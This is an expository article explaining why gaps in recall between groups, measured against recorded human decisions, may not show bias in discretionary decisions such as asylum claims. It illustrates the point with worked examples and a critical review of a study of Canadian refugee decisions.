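# Gaps between groups in fairness metrics for discretionary decisions: when they show bias and when they do not

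## What recall measures when the label is a human decision

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision-maker or a computer model treats different groups of people. Auditors compute such metrics for courts, employers, lenders and public agencies. One common method is to train a model to predict past decisions, measure how well it predicts them for each group, and treat a difference between the groups as a possible sign of bias. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that analysts of machine learning often read such differences as fairness violations, for instance in health care.

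The method is easiest to defend where later events reveal the right answer. A borrower repays or defaults, whatever the lender thought. With an asylum claim or a job application, the file usually records only what the official or employer decided, not what they should have decided, so the auditor compares the model with decisions that may themselves be unfair.

A disparity is any measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. For example, the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) listed wide racial gaps in schooling, pay and imprisonment without concluding that discrimination had produced them. Discrimination is treating people of equal merit differently by group, whether directly or through other characteristics.

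Differential treatment, close to what American law calls disparate treatment, occurs when a decision-maker treats someone less favourably because of their group. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that does not refer to the group still disadvantages its members without sufficient reason, such as when an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record but gains little from doing so.

### An asylum claim

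In a discretionary decision, the rules leave the official room for judgement, so more than one outcome may be defensible. Asylum is a good example. Under the American rule, as set out in the question presented in the US Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2025), a refugee is a person with a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. An immigration judge decides the claim, and a claimant who loses may appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal court.

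Applying that definition takes judgment, unlike applying a speed limit. The judge has to decide whether the claimant is telling the truth, often with few papers and no other witness. The judge also has to weigh questions of degree, such as whether two beatings and a string of threats amount to persecution, and whether the fear is well founded given what the judge can learn about conditions in the claimant's country. So two conscientious judges can hear the same person and disagree about whether the definition is met.

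Most audits use the judge's recorded decision to grant or refuse as the label. That decision may differ from the merit of the case, which is whether it should have received the favourable decision under the applicable standard. To measure merit, an auditor would need a reference standard, meaning an independent source of information on which decisions were correct or justifiable. Case files do not normally contain one.

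### The metrics, from one table of counts

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 past claims from group A and 1,000 from group B, and a model that predicts whether officials granted each claim. The invented counts below show how the predictions compare with the decisions.

| | Granted, model predicts grant | Granted, model predicts refusal | Refused, model predicts grant | Refused, model predicts refusal |
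|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 100 | 60 | 540 |
| Group B | 120 | 80 | 40 | 760 |

The base rate is the share of a group's cases that are positive, which here means granted. The base rate by record is therefore 40% (400 in 1,000) for group A and 20% for group B. The base rate by merit, the share of claims that deserved a grant, could be higher or lower than these figures, and the table contains no information about it.

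Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of granted claims for which the model predicted a grant. It is 75% in group A (300 of 400) and 60% in group B (120 of 200). The false positive rate is the share of refused claims for which the model predicted a grant. It is 10% in group A (60 of 600) and 5% in group B (40 of 800). Precision is the share of the model's predicted grants that officials had in fact granted. It is 83% in group A (300 of 360) and 75% in group B (120 of 160).

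*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, writes all of these as conditional probabilities. Recall is the chance of a positive prediction given a positive label, and precision is the chance of a positive label given a positive prediction. The choice of metric matters even in this small table. Group B has lower recall and precision but higher accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct (88% against 84%). This is because accuracy also counts correctly predicted refusals, and group B has many of them.

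Equal opportunity is the criterion that recall should be the same in every group. It comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Writing Y for the label and P for the prediction, they require that

Pr(P = 1 given Y = 1, group A) = Pr(P = 1 given Y = 1, group B).

The model in the table misses this criterion by 15 percentage points. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion from the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates.

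They conditioned on the label because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity, the older demand that a model accept the same share of every group. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. And if groups differ in how often they repay, even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would violate demographic parity. Equal opportunity avoids both problems by comparing only people with Y = 1, on the reasoning that those who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

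All of this assumes that Y = 1 picks out the right people, which is roughly true in the paper's own case study. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. That label does not depend on the lender's opinion of the borrower. With one cutoff for everybody, black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who did not default. But besides loan repayment, the paper's examples of favourable outcomes include college admission and promotion at work, which are decisions that somebody made. A gap in recall does not mean the same thing for those two outcomes as it does for loan repayment, even though the formula is the same.

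*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes this literature as having "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". For example, analysts of loan default commonly code default as positive, which reverses the meaning of a false positive. In what follows, "positive" always means a grant.

### Merit, record and prediction

Three variables describe each claim. Merit, M, is 1 if the claimant should have received asylum. The recorded decision, D, is 1 if the official granted asylum. The prediction, P, is 1 if the model predicts a grant.

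Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use a similar diagram for models that support human decisions. They separate the target that people care about, which nobody observes, from the proxy label in the data, such as the cost of medical care in place of medical need or a supervisor's review in place of job performance. The diagram also includes the human decision and the algorithm's prediction. When an auditor trains a model on recorded decisions, the human decision is the proxy label, so a fault in the decisions is also a fault in the labels used to evaluate the model.

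With three variables there are three recalls, and writers on fairness can easily slide from one to another.

| Quantity | In words | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(P = 1 given D = 1), the model's recall against the record | Of the claims officials granted, the share the model predicted they would grant | How completely the model reproduces the officials' grants |
| Pr(D = 1 given M = 1), the officials' recall against merit | Of the claims that deserved a grant, the share officials granted | How often deserving claimants get asylum |
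| Pr(P = 1 given M = 1), the model's recall against merit | Of the claims that deserved a grant, the share for which the model predicts one | How often deserving claimants would get asylum if the predictions became the decisions |

To audit officials' past conduct, an auditor needs the officials' recall against merit. The model is only a tool for the audit, and nobody intends to use it to make decisions. When an agency plans to deploy a model, the auditor needs the model's recall against merit to assess what will happen to claimants once its predictions affect decisions. Most auditors can compute only recall against the record, which isn't enough for either audit without further assumptions.

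Equal opportunity can be a sensible criterion for an audit before deployment. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) concerns a programme that can help only some of the people who need it. Recall there is the share of people in need whom the programme reaches, so a recall gap means that people with the same need have different chances of getting help depending on their group. The paper adds that setting a different score threshold for each group could reduce a large gap without lowering overall precision. The argument holds to the extent that the data identify the people in need.

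In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), the denominator of recall for a job-matching system is the number of applicants whom employers hired. This excludes good applicants whom employers rejected for bad reasons. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, likewise used recorded grants as the label when they compared recall across groups of refugee claimants in Canada.

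Some algebra shows how much is missing. Let r be the officials' recall against merit. Among deserving claims that officials granted, let a be the share for which the model predicts a grant, and among deserving claims that officials refused, let b be that share. Then

Pr(P = 1 given M = 1) = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Recall against the record gives information about a, and equals a if officials never granted an undeserving claim. It gives no information about r or b, because both depend on the deserving claims that officials refused, which have the same label in the data as every other refusal. If officials decided every claim correctly (D = M), the model's two recalls must be equal. They can also be equal when officials made mistakes, for instance if officials granted no undeserving claim and a happens to equal b, but an auditor who has only the record cannot check whether a equals b.

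*Classification* concedes part of this point. The chapter defends comparing error rates on the ground that the target variable "gives us a sense of merit" by identifying which people have an equal claim to acceptance. It also accepts the objection that many targets reflect existing injustice, and that equalizing error rates against an inadequate target achieves nothing. It replies that this objection applies to all supervised learning on such data, and that people who cannot agree on an adequate target should perhaps not train the model at all. That is good advice for an agency about to deploy a model, but an auditor is in a different position because the decisions have already been made and suspicion about them is the reason for the audit.

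### A gap without discrimination

Suppose groups A and B each file 1,000 asylum claims, of which 300 deserve asylum. Officials read the documents and hear the claimants testify, and they grant all 300 deserving claims in each group and no others. The model has only the documents, and predicts a grant when they support the claim. The documents support 270 of the deserving claims in group A but only 180 in group B, perhaps because people fleeing group B's country rarely get out with papers.

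Recall against the record is then 270 of 300 (90%) in group A and 180 of 300 (60%) in group B. An auditor who used equal opportunity to test the officials would report a gap of 30 points, even though the officials granted every deserving claim and so had 100% recall against merit in both groups. The gap arises because the officials had information the model lacked, and because that information mattered more for group B. Guerdan and colleagues include the same asymmetry in their diagram and give the example of a social worker who weighs what callers said on the telephone, which the model does not receive.

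An agency that planned to replace the hearing with this model would have to interpret the same 30-point gap differently. Since every decision in the example was correct, the model's recall against merit is also 90% and 60%. In use, it would refuse 30 deserving claimants from group A and 120 from group B. The gap is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to deploy the model, but it is not evidence against the officials.

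### Discrimination without a gap

Suppose each group still has 300 deserving claims, but the documents are now good enough to identify all of them. Officials grant all 300 in group A but refuse 150 in group B. Those 150 all come from one office, where officials refuse every deserving claim and nobody from group A files. The model's inputs include the office.

A model trained on these decisions will learn that well-documented claims succeed except at that office. It will predict every grant correctly (300 of 300 in group A and 150 of 150 in group B), so its recall against the record is 100% in both groups. Its precision is also 100%. Its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds too. But the officials' recall against merit is 100% in group A and 50% in group B. If deployed, the model would continue their practice and have the same recall against merit.

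| | No discrimination: group A | No discrimination: group B | Discrimination: group A | Discrimination: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's recall against the record | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Officials' recall against merit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Model's recall against merit | 90% | 60% | 100% | 50% |

Recall against the record counts only people who were granted asylum, so it leaves out the 150 claimants who were wrongly refused. Their refusals show up only in group B's lower grant rate, which is 15% compared with 30% for group A. Group B's rate would also be 15% if only 150 of its claims had deserved asylum.

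Without information about the office or group membership, the model will predict a grant for all 600 well-documented claims. Recall against the record stays at 100% in both groups, but precision in group B falls to 50%, because officials refused half of the group B claims that the model predicted they would grant. This model copies the officials less accurately than the one that used the office, but its decisions would be fairer, because its recall against merit is 100% in both groups. An auditor should notice the fall in precision, but it would not prove much on its own, since officials with good reasons that the documents do not show would produce the same figure.

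*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes another way that figures can be equal when treatment is unequal. A model can favour a group on one feature and disadvantage it on another, so that the two effects cancel in the totals. In the office example, the figures are equal without any cancelling because the people whom officials unfairly refused are already missing from the denominator.

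The discrimination is differential treatment if the staff turn people away because they belong to group B. It is closer to disparate impact if the staff are equally harsh with anyone who files there and only group B lives nearby. The data cannot distinguish the two, because no one from group A files at that office.

### Why the counts cannot settle it

A different statistic on the same data would not solve the problem, as a small change to the missing-documents example shows. Group B's record there consists of 1,000 claims and 300 grants, of which the model predicted 180. Suppose that 600 of the claims had deserved asylum and that officials had refused 300 of them, each lacking supporting documents. The counts would be the same, and the model's recall against the record would still be 60%, but the officials' recall against merit would fall from 100% to 50%. Any calculation that uses only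 group, decision and prediction would give the same result in both cases.

Hardt and colleagues proved a related result that holds even when the labels are accurate. They call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the label, the group and the model's score, and they constructed two situations that no such test can distinguish. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with a feature that only marks the group, such as the language spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score is a single feature, such as wealth, that directly predicts repayment and is distributed unevenly between the groups. With suitably chosen distributions, the label, group and score have the same joint distribution in both situations. Access to the features does not help much unless the analyst is willing to say what they mean or what causes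 what.

The paper therefore does not treat meeting its criterion as conclusive "proof of fairness", or violating it as proof of unfairness. It treats a measured gap as a reason to study the particular field more closely. Its advice to "choose reliable target variables" is harder to follow for asylum decisions than for bank lending.

### When the law permits either answer

Discretionary decisions often have more than one acceptable answer, though so far we have assumed that each claim has a single correct one, even if nobody wrote it down. In *Dunsmuir v. New Brunswick* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada reduced the standards for reviewing officials' decisions to two. Under correctness, judges work out the answer themselves and substitute it if they disagree with the official's. Under reasonableness, which usually applies to questions of fact, discretion and policy, they ask, among other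 things, whether the decision falls within "a range of possible, acceptable outcomes". If that range includes both granting and refusing a claim, M has no single value for that claim.

American courts now similarly defer on a central question in asylum, whether what happened to a claimant was persecution. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously on March 4 in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) that the Board's finding of no persecution stands unless a reasonable adjudicator would be "compelled to conclude to the contrary", even where nobody disputes the facts, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court upholds administrative deference in asylum persecution case*. Before the ruling, six federal circuits had decided the question afresh and five had deferred, according to Valdez (2026) in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access to Judicial Review*.

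In the American case, deference can fairly be read as a rule about who decides. On that reading, the claims pending in those six circuits still had right answers after March 4, although judges stopped looking for them, so M still exists and an expert panel might try to find it. The Canadian wording goes further because it refers to several outcomes that are all defensible on the facts and the law. The range is not always wide, however. Mondaq's *Reasonableness prevails but it's starting to look like correctness* explains that in *Mason v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada found only one reasonable interpretation of a disputed provision of immigration law. Some claims therefore have a definite M and others do not, so an auditor needs three categories: claims that officials must grant, claims they must refuse, and claims where either answer is permissible.

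The result of an audit can depend on how the auditor counts claims that officials may either grant or refuse. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 claims, officials must grant 200, must refuse 500 and may decide the other 300 either way. They decide all the clear claims correctly and grant 200 of the open ones in group A and 50 in group B. If the auditor counts open claims as deserving, the officials' recall against merit is 400 of 500, or 80%, in group A and 250 of 500, or 50%, in group B. If the auditor counts them as undeserving, recall is 200 of 200, or 100%, in both groups, so there is no gap.

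A court would uphold each of the 350 refusals among the open claims if it reviewed them one at a time, but the officials may still have acted unfairly. If the open claims in the two groups are equally strong, officials have treated people of equal merit differently according to their group, which is discrimination even though no single outcome was wrong. Officials may use their judgement to refuse a borderline claim, but they may not use the claimant's group to choose which borderline claims to refuse.

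Comparing grant rates among open claims, 67% against 17%, would expose this, but the auditor must know which claims were open. Court rulings are of limited help. In *Vavilov*, the 2019 judgment that replaced the *Dunsmuir* framework, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a court reviewing for reasonableness does not look for the "correct" solution. The court also does not try to establish the range of conclusions that were open to the official, according to the passage of the judgment quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II*.

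## An audit of Canadian refugee decisions

In 2025, Barale and colleagues tested whether machine learning can distinguish unfair disparities in refugee decisions from lawful variation. Their data came from AsyLex, a collection of 59,112 published documents from Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, dated 1996 to 2022. The Board's Refugee Protection Division hears each claim first, and its Refugee Appeal Division hears appeals. By their count, tribunal members (called "judges" in the paper) granted 27.1% of the claims and refused the rest.

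### Three methods, one set of decisions

In the simplest method, the researchers compared grant rates by judge, hearing city, claimant's gender and other features that software had already extracted from the documents.

The researchers also sorted the decisions into two clusters by wording and checked whether the clusters differed in outcome, judge or type of claimant. An OpenAI model turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts, and an algorithm formed the clusters from these lists.

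Finally, they trained two models to predict whether a claim had succeeded. One was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, trained on the extracted features. The other was a small neural network trained on the full text of the decisions.

They analysed the full dataset and a subset of 592 decisions by six judges (427 refusals and 165 grants). Three of these judges had refused every claim, and the other three had above-average grant rates.

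| | Grant rates | Text clusters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | From 0% to 100% | In the subset, low-grant judges wrote 85.8% of one cluster and high-grant judges 98.1% of the other | The judge's identity alone gave 73.2% accuracy |
| Year | 2.5% in 2000, 40.1% in 2012 | No significant difference | The hearing date was the most influential feature |
| City | Ottawa 28.4 points below Winnipeg | No significant difference | Little influence |
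| Claimant | Women 20%, minors 16.4%, LGBTQIA+ claimants 12.2%, average 26.3% | Differences by country of citizenship only | Gender, age and LGBTQIA+ status had 5.6% of total influence |
| Legal ground | Low-grant judges cited religion and nationality more often, high-grant judges race and political opinion | In the subset, the share citing race differed by 33.3 points | Less influence than procedural features |

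The clusters corresponded closely to the outcomes. In the full dataset, claimants won 7.2% of the cases in one cluster and 40.6% in the other, which contained 89.3% of all grants. Decisions in the first cluster focused more on credibility, and those in the second focused more on family ties and vulnerability.

Barale and colleagues conclude that the methods disagree too often for any of them to be a reliable guide to fairness, but some of the disagreement comes from the statistics they chose. For example, they see a conflict between finding that judges' grant rates vary hugely and finding that predictions from the judge's identity are barely more accurate than always predicting refusal, which is right 72.9% of the time. The two findings are compatible. If one judge grants 5% of claims and another grants 45%, and they hear equally many, refusal is the best guess for both. A model will then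 be right 75% of the time whether or not it has the judge's name. The name improves accuracy only if some judges grant more than half their cases.

The paper also reports that context, such as dates and judges, had more influence on the random forest than legal content, such as credibility findings and the ground of persecution (37% of total influence against 15%). But the software extracted some features much better than others. *AsyLex* (Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, reports an F1 score of 89 for dates in the main text and 50 for legal grounds, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. A feature that is often missing or wrong will have little influence on a model even if judges always rely on it.

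### Recall by group

To compare groups, Barale and colleagues used equal opportunity, with the recorded decision as the label.

| | Grant rate | Forest: recall | Forest: accuracy | Network: recall | Network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 80.8% | 75.5% | 99.8% | 89.6% |
| Men | Not given | 86.1% | 80.6% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Cases with minors | 16.4% | 88.7% | 84.9% | 99.5% | 95.5% |
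| LGBTQIA+ claimants | 12.2% | 93.9% | 88.6% | 98.1% | 94.3% |
| All | 26.3% | 82.7% | 79.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |

LGBTQIA+ claimants have the highest recall under the random forest, 13.1 points above women, but the lowest grant rate in the table. At that rate, judges would grant 122 of 1,000 LGBTQIA+ claims, and the forest would correctly predict about 115 of the 122. Recall leaves out the 878 claimants whom the judges would refuse, so it does not measure a group's chance of success, although the paper describes equal opportunity as requiring "an equal chance of success across groups". An auditor who read recall that way would wrongly conclude that LGBTQIA+ claimants had done best.

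The recall gap between women and men also changes sign depending on the model. Recall is 5.3 points higher for men under the random forest and 2 points higher for women under the neural network. The judges and their decisions are the same in both cases, so switching models could not reverse the gap if it measured how judges treated women.

Barale and colleagues write that structural bias could produce the gaps, but so could differences in the mix of cases, incomplete features or imbalance in the sample. They do not claim that the gaps prove discrimination, and they say group recall is difficult to interpret without ground truth about which decisions were correct or justifiable.

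The forest is also a weak model for this purpose. If 20% of the women in the test data won their cases, as in the dataset generally, a rule that predicted refusal for every woman would be right 80% of the time. The forest was right 75.5% of the time. Unlike that rule, it finds most of the grants, but it also predicts grants in many cases that were refused.

### When group membership is part of the claim

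A person's religion or sexual orientation is normally irrelevant to merit in hiring or lending, but it can be the basis of a refugee claim. Canada's statute, which Rehaag (2024) quotes in *Claim Types in Canada's Refugee Determination System*, recognises the same five grounds of persecution as the American rule, including membership in a particular social group. In *Canada v. Ward* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada held that such groups include those whose members share an innate or unchangeable characteristic, and noted that people persecuted for their gender or sexual orientation can qualify.

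A judge who ignored group membership would therefore be misapplying the law. If a country imprisons gay men but leaves most other people alone, a gay man from that country may have a strong claim while his straight brother has none, even though they differ only in sexual orientation. Nationality is also a legitimate factor because conditions differ between countries. From 2013 to 2021, 95% of claimants from Iran succeeded, compared with 38% of those from India.

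Barale and colleagues cite this overlap as one reason standard fairness metrics can make lawful decisions look unfair. The objection is strongest against demographic parity, because there is no reason to expect equal grant rates when the law makes some groups' claims stronger. It is weaker against equal recall measured against merit, because a gay man with a well-founded fear of persecution should have the same chance of protection as a political dissident with one.

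Group membership can also be in dispute. A judge may refuse a claim because the evidence did not persuade them that the claimant is gay. Software that searches the decision for words such as "homosexual" or "lesbian" may still put that claimant in the LGBTQIA+ group. The group then includes people whom judges did not believe were members, and most of them will have lost for that reason. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (Rehaag, 2026) handled the problem by classifying claims by what the claimant alleged, whether or not the tribunal believed it. This defines the group clearly, but an auditor still cannot tell which of the disbelieved claimants were telling the truth.

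Judges can discriminate in this kind of assessment. Under the Board's Guideline 9, members should not count a delay in disclosing sexual orientation, by itself, against a claimant's credibility, because people may fear reprisals or need time to accept their identity. A judge who routinely held such delays against people would disadvantage gay claimants, even though each refusal would look like an ordinary finding about honesty.

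### Which decisions the Board publishes

AsyLex contains only published decisions, which differ greatly from the Board's whole caseload. Rehaag's 2024 article used the Board's own data on 113,000 claims it decided from 2013 to 2021. Excluding withdrawn or abandoned claims, 70% succeeded. The success rate was 77% for claims based on sexual orientation and 70% for those based on gender or domestic violence. In AsyLex, LGBTQIA+ claimants won only 12.2% of cases, less than half the dataset's average. The years and categories do not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

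A better explanation is that the published record consists mostly of cases that claimants had already lost once. People who win at the first hearing have no reason to appeal, and the government rarely appeals. Refused claimants brought 1,812 of the 1,871 appeals in 2013 and 2014. The Board also publishes few first-instance decisions (828 in 2012, when it decided 24,747 claims), and for much of the period it usually did not write reasons when it granted protection. Rehaag warns in the 2026 study that absolute rates in published decisions therefore reveal little about the refugee system. He considers it safer to compare groups within one source and one level of the system, but AsyLex mixes first hearings with appeals.

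The same practice may explain some of the 0% grant rates. A judge who granted many claims but wrote reasons only for refusals would appear in AsyLex to have refused every claim. Three of the six judges in the subset have no recorded grants.

Women, minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants appeared disproportionately before those three judges. Grant rates were higher before the other three, by 20 percentage points for minors and 54 for LGBTQIA+ claimants. Barale and colleagues infer that the Board does not assign cases at random. This is plausible, and if so, judges' grant rates may differ because their cases do. The increases themselves are less informative, because the first three judges refused everyone, so moving a case to the others could only raise the claimant's chances. The paper also reports a tiny p-value (about 10⁻²⁷) for the difference in grant rates between the two sets of judges, but the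 researchers had chosen the judges for that difference.

Many of the documents may not concern refugee claims. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2023) explain in *Automated Refugee Case Analysis* that they collected the documents by searching the Board's decisions on CanLII, a public legal database, for the word "refugee". The Board also has an Immigration Appeal Division, which hears disputes about matters such as family sponsorship, and one of the two sample documents in the AsyLex paper is from that division. AsyLex has 3,686 documents from 2012, although the Board published only 828 first-instance refugee decisions that year and the Refugee Appeal Division did not open until December 15.

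AsyLex may contain many immigration appeals that are not about asylum. Barale and colleagues say that 92.19% of the cases are refugee appeals. That figure covers only the 23,022 documents in which the software could identify the tribunal, so it implies about 21,200 refugee appeals. But *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025), which describes an open collection of Canadian case law, lists only 14,022 refugee appeal decisions up to July 2024. Also, the second most common phrase that the software extracted as a description of the claimant is "canadian citizen", which could describe a person sponsoring a spouse but not a person seeking refuge in Canada. If AsyLex does contain many immigration appeals, some of its "grants" have nothing to do with asylum, and some of the variation between years, cities and judges comes from differences in the type of proceeding.

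### Finding the verdict in the text

The neural network was right 94.9% of the time, but its task was made easier because a published decision normally states its own result. AsyLex's outcome labels also come from those statements. Software picked out short passages such as "appeal is dismissed", and a second model classified each one as a grant or a refusal. For 1,682 documents, the researchers searched for keywords and checked the result by hand. According to the counts in the AsyLex paper by Barale and colleagues, they obtained a definite outcome for 26,655 documents in total, fewer than half of the collection. Of these, 7,020 (26.3%) were grants.

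A short passage from a decision may not show who won. When the government appeals against a grant and the tribunal dismisses the appeal, the claimant has won, and Rehaag codes the case that way. A model given only the words "appeal is dismissed" cannot distinguish such a case from a claimant's failed appeal, although government appeals are too rare for this to change the totals much.

The more serious problem is leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs contain the answer. The fairness study doesn't mention removing the verdict from the text before the network processed it, so the network may have identified outcomes stated in the text rather than forecast them from information available beforehand. Studies often confuse these two tasks. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review by Medvedeva and McBride, which found that only 12 of 171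 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually did so.

In the AsyLex paper's experiments, models classified outcomes far more accurately when the text included the verdict. The best model classified passages stating the result with 99.3% accuracy. With only cover-page details, such as dates, city and tribunal, the best accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 72.4% for always predicting refusal.

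Deleting the verdict would help, but might not be enough. *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference* (2024) points out that judges write decisions after learning the facts, in order to justify the outcome. A judge who has decided to refuse will tend to describe the testimony in terms that support refusal, and deleting the verdict leaves those terms in the text.

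*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) measured the effect in judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal. The researchers identified 200 three-word phrases that revealed the outcome. A model trained only on those phrases had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each outcome) of 56.1, compared with 62.3 for a model trained on the full text. When they hid the phrases from the full-text model during testing, its score fell only to 60.9. The model therefore also relied on other information, which may have been legal substance, subtler traces of the outcome, or both.

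The random forest in the Canadian study has a milder form of the problem. One version used features meant to capture what a judge would know before the hearing, such as the claimant's origin and the documents in evidence. But the software extracted these features from the finished decision, so a supporting letter counted only if the judge chose to mention it.

Leakage makes the reversal between women and men less puzzling. If the network mostly detects verdicts, its recall depends on how clearly the decisions state them and how accurately the software labelled them. Its 2-point gap could arise because decisions about men had more unusual wording. The forest's gap depends instead on how well dates, places and other extracted features predict grants. We can't tell from either gap whether women with deserving claims were less likely to get protection.

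### Problems with the reported figures

The recall table gives no group sizes or confidence intervals, so readers cannot judge which differences might be due to chance. But the network's results put a rough limit on men's share of the grants. The network missed 0.2% of all grants but 2.2% of grants to men. The missed grants to men cannot outnumber all missed grants, so if both figures describe the same test data, men received at most about 12% of the grants, even allowing for rounding. This would make sense if the software had failed to identify the claimant's gender in most cases, in which case the comparison between women and men would leave out most claimants.

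Small numbers affect the grant rates too. AsyLex has only 183 documents from 2000, so the 2.5% grant rate for that year represents at most five grants. About 135 documents came from hearings in Winnipeg, which the paper compares with Ottawa.

The description of the training is also confusing. The researchers say they oversampled "the minority class (rejections)", meaning that they added extra copies of refusals to balance the forest's training data. But refusals were 72.9% of cases, so this would have made the imbalance worse. The wording is probably a slip, because the *Dataset Card for AsyLex* codes refusals as 0 and grants as 1, and the earlier AsyLex paper describes oversampling grants. If the labels really were reversed, the 93.9% recall for LGBTQIA+ claimants would be the share of their refusals that the model correctly predicted, rather than of their grants. The accuracy and recall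 figures are arithmetically possible either way. A table of correct and incorrect predictions for each group would settle the question.

Another inconsistency concerns the forest's macro F1 of 89.8 and its test accuracy of 79.1%. With two possible outcomes, macro F1 cannot be higher than accuracy for the same predictions. If a model makes e errors in total and correctly predicts t cases of one outcome, the F1 for that outcome is

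2t / (2t + e).

For a given number of correct predictions, the average of the two F1 scores is highest when half of those predictions are grants and half are refusals. It then equals accuracy, so it cannot exceed accuracy on the same data. The two figures must therefore come from different data. The researchers may have calculated F1 on data with duplicated cases and accuracy on an untouched test set. The paper's claim of accuracy "up to 93.8%" has the same problem, since 93.8 is the macro F1 for the six-judge subset, where test accuracy was 77.0%. It is also unclear which data produced the recall figures.

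### Which conclusions hold up

Barale and colleagues acknowledge that published decisions are a skewed sample, but argue that this does not undermine their main point, because they compare the methods with one another and not with the truth. This is a good defence of their narrower conclusion, that gaps in recall between groups cannot show whether refugee decisions were fair. Even a complete set of Canadian decisions since 1996 would not show which claims had merit.

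Their broader conclusion, that current machine-learning methods are "fundamentally limited" in assessing legal fairness, needs more support. Some of the disagreement between methods probably comes from badly extracted features, leaked verdicts and the use of accuracy to detect differences between judges. Better data could reduce all three. The researchers also did not test any design that randomly assigned similar cases to different judges or had independent experts review the decisions. They call for causal methods and for datasets that annotate judges' reasons, which suggests that they also think computational audits could improve.

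The study supports much weaker conclusions about the Board. Large differences between judges are probably real, since earlier research found them in a different set of Canadian cases. But the range from 0% to 100% may be due in large part to which decisions were published and how cases were assigned. The 12.2% grant rate for LGBTQIA+ claimants is not a usable estimate of their chances in Canada, and the recall figures are not evidence that judges favoured or discriminated against them.

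## Differences in the mix of cases

Barale and colleagues offered case mix, the distribution of case types and strengths within a group, as one innocent explanation for their recall gaps. If one group has more claims that are hard to predict, its recall will be lower even when the model works equally well on each type of claim in both groups.

### Recall as an average over case types

Suppose a model predicts a grant for 90% of the simple claims that officials granted and for 50% of the complex ones, and that these figures are the same in groups A and B. Simple claims make up 80% of group A's grants but only 40% of group B's. Each group's recall is the average of the two figures, weighted by its own mix:

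Group A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Group B: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

The 16-point gap comes entirely from the mix of cases. An auditor can check this by standardising, which means applying the same weights to both groups. If simple claims made up 60% of the grants in each group, both groups would have recall of 0.74.

Recall may also differ within a type. Suppose the model finds only 40% of group B's complex grants, which makes group B's recall 0.60 and the gap 22 points. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) show how to split such a difference by using a shared mix of cases as an intermediate step. With the 60/40 mix, the steps are as follows.

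| | Recall | Change from the row above | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, own mix | 0.82 | | |
| Group A, shared mix | 0.74 | −8 points | Case mix |
| Group B, shared mix | 0.70 | −4 points | Recall within types |
| Group B, own mix | 0.60 | −10 points | Case mix |

Case mix accounts for 18 of the 22 points here, but that figure depends on which shared mix is used to weight both groups. Using group A's mix would leave a gap of 2 points within types, and using group B's would leave 6. Both are valid, so auditors should choose the mix before they see the results, or report more than one. Cai and colleagues also require that the shared mix contain only cases that occur in both groups. If every claim from a particular war zone belongs to group B, no weighting can show how well the model would predict such claims from group A.

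An average over types of case can also hide differences that cancel out, such as when the model does worse for group B on one type and better on another. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) covers models that lose accuracy in a new setting. It proposes searching for subgroups above a minimum size where the model's performance has changed by more than a chosen amount.

The types may be too broad. "Complex" could cover both a claim with one disputed document and a claim with no documents, and group B might have more of the latter. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) points out that groups reweighted to the same profile can still differ in composition within each profile. It measures this leftover difference by adding up the absolute differences between the two groups' shares of each finer category and halving the sum. If 70% of group A's complex grants and 40% of group B's have some documents,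 the leftover difference is 0.3, and standardising by "simple" and "complex" will not remove its effect on recall.

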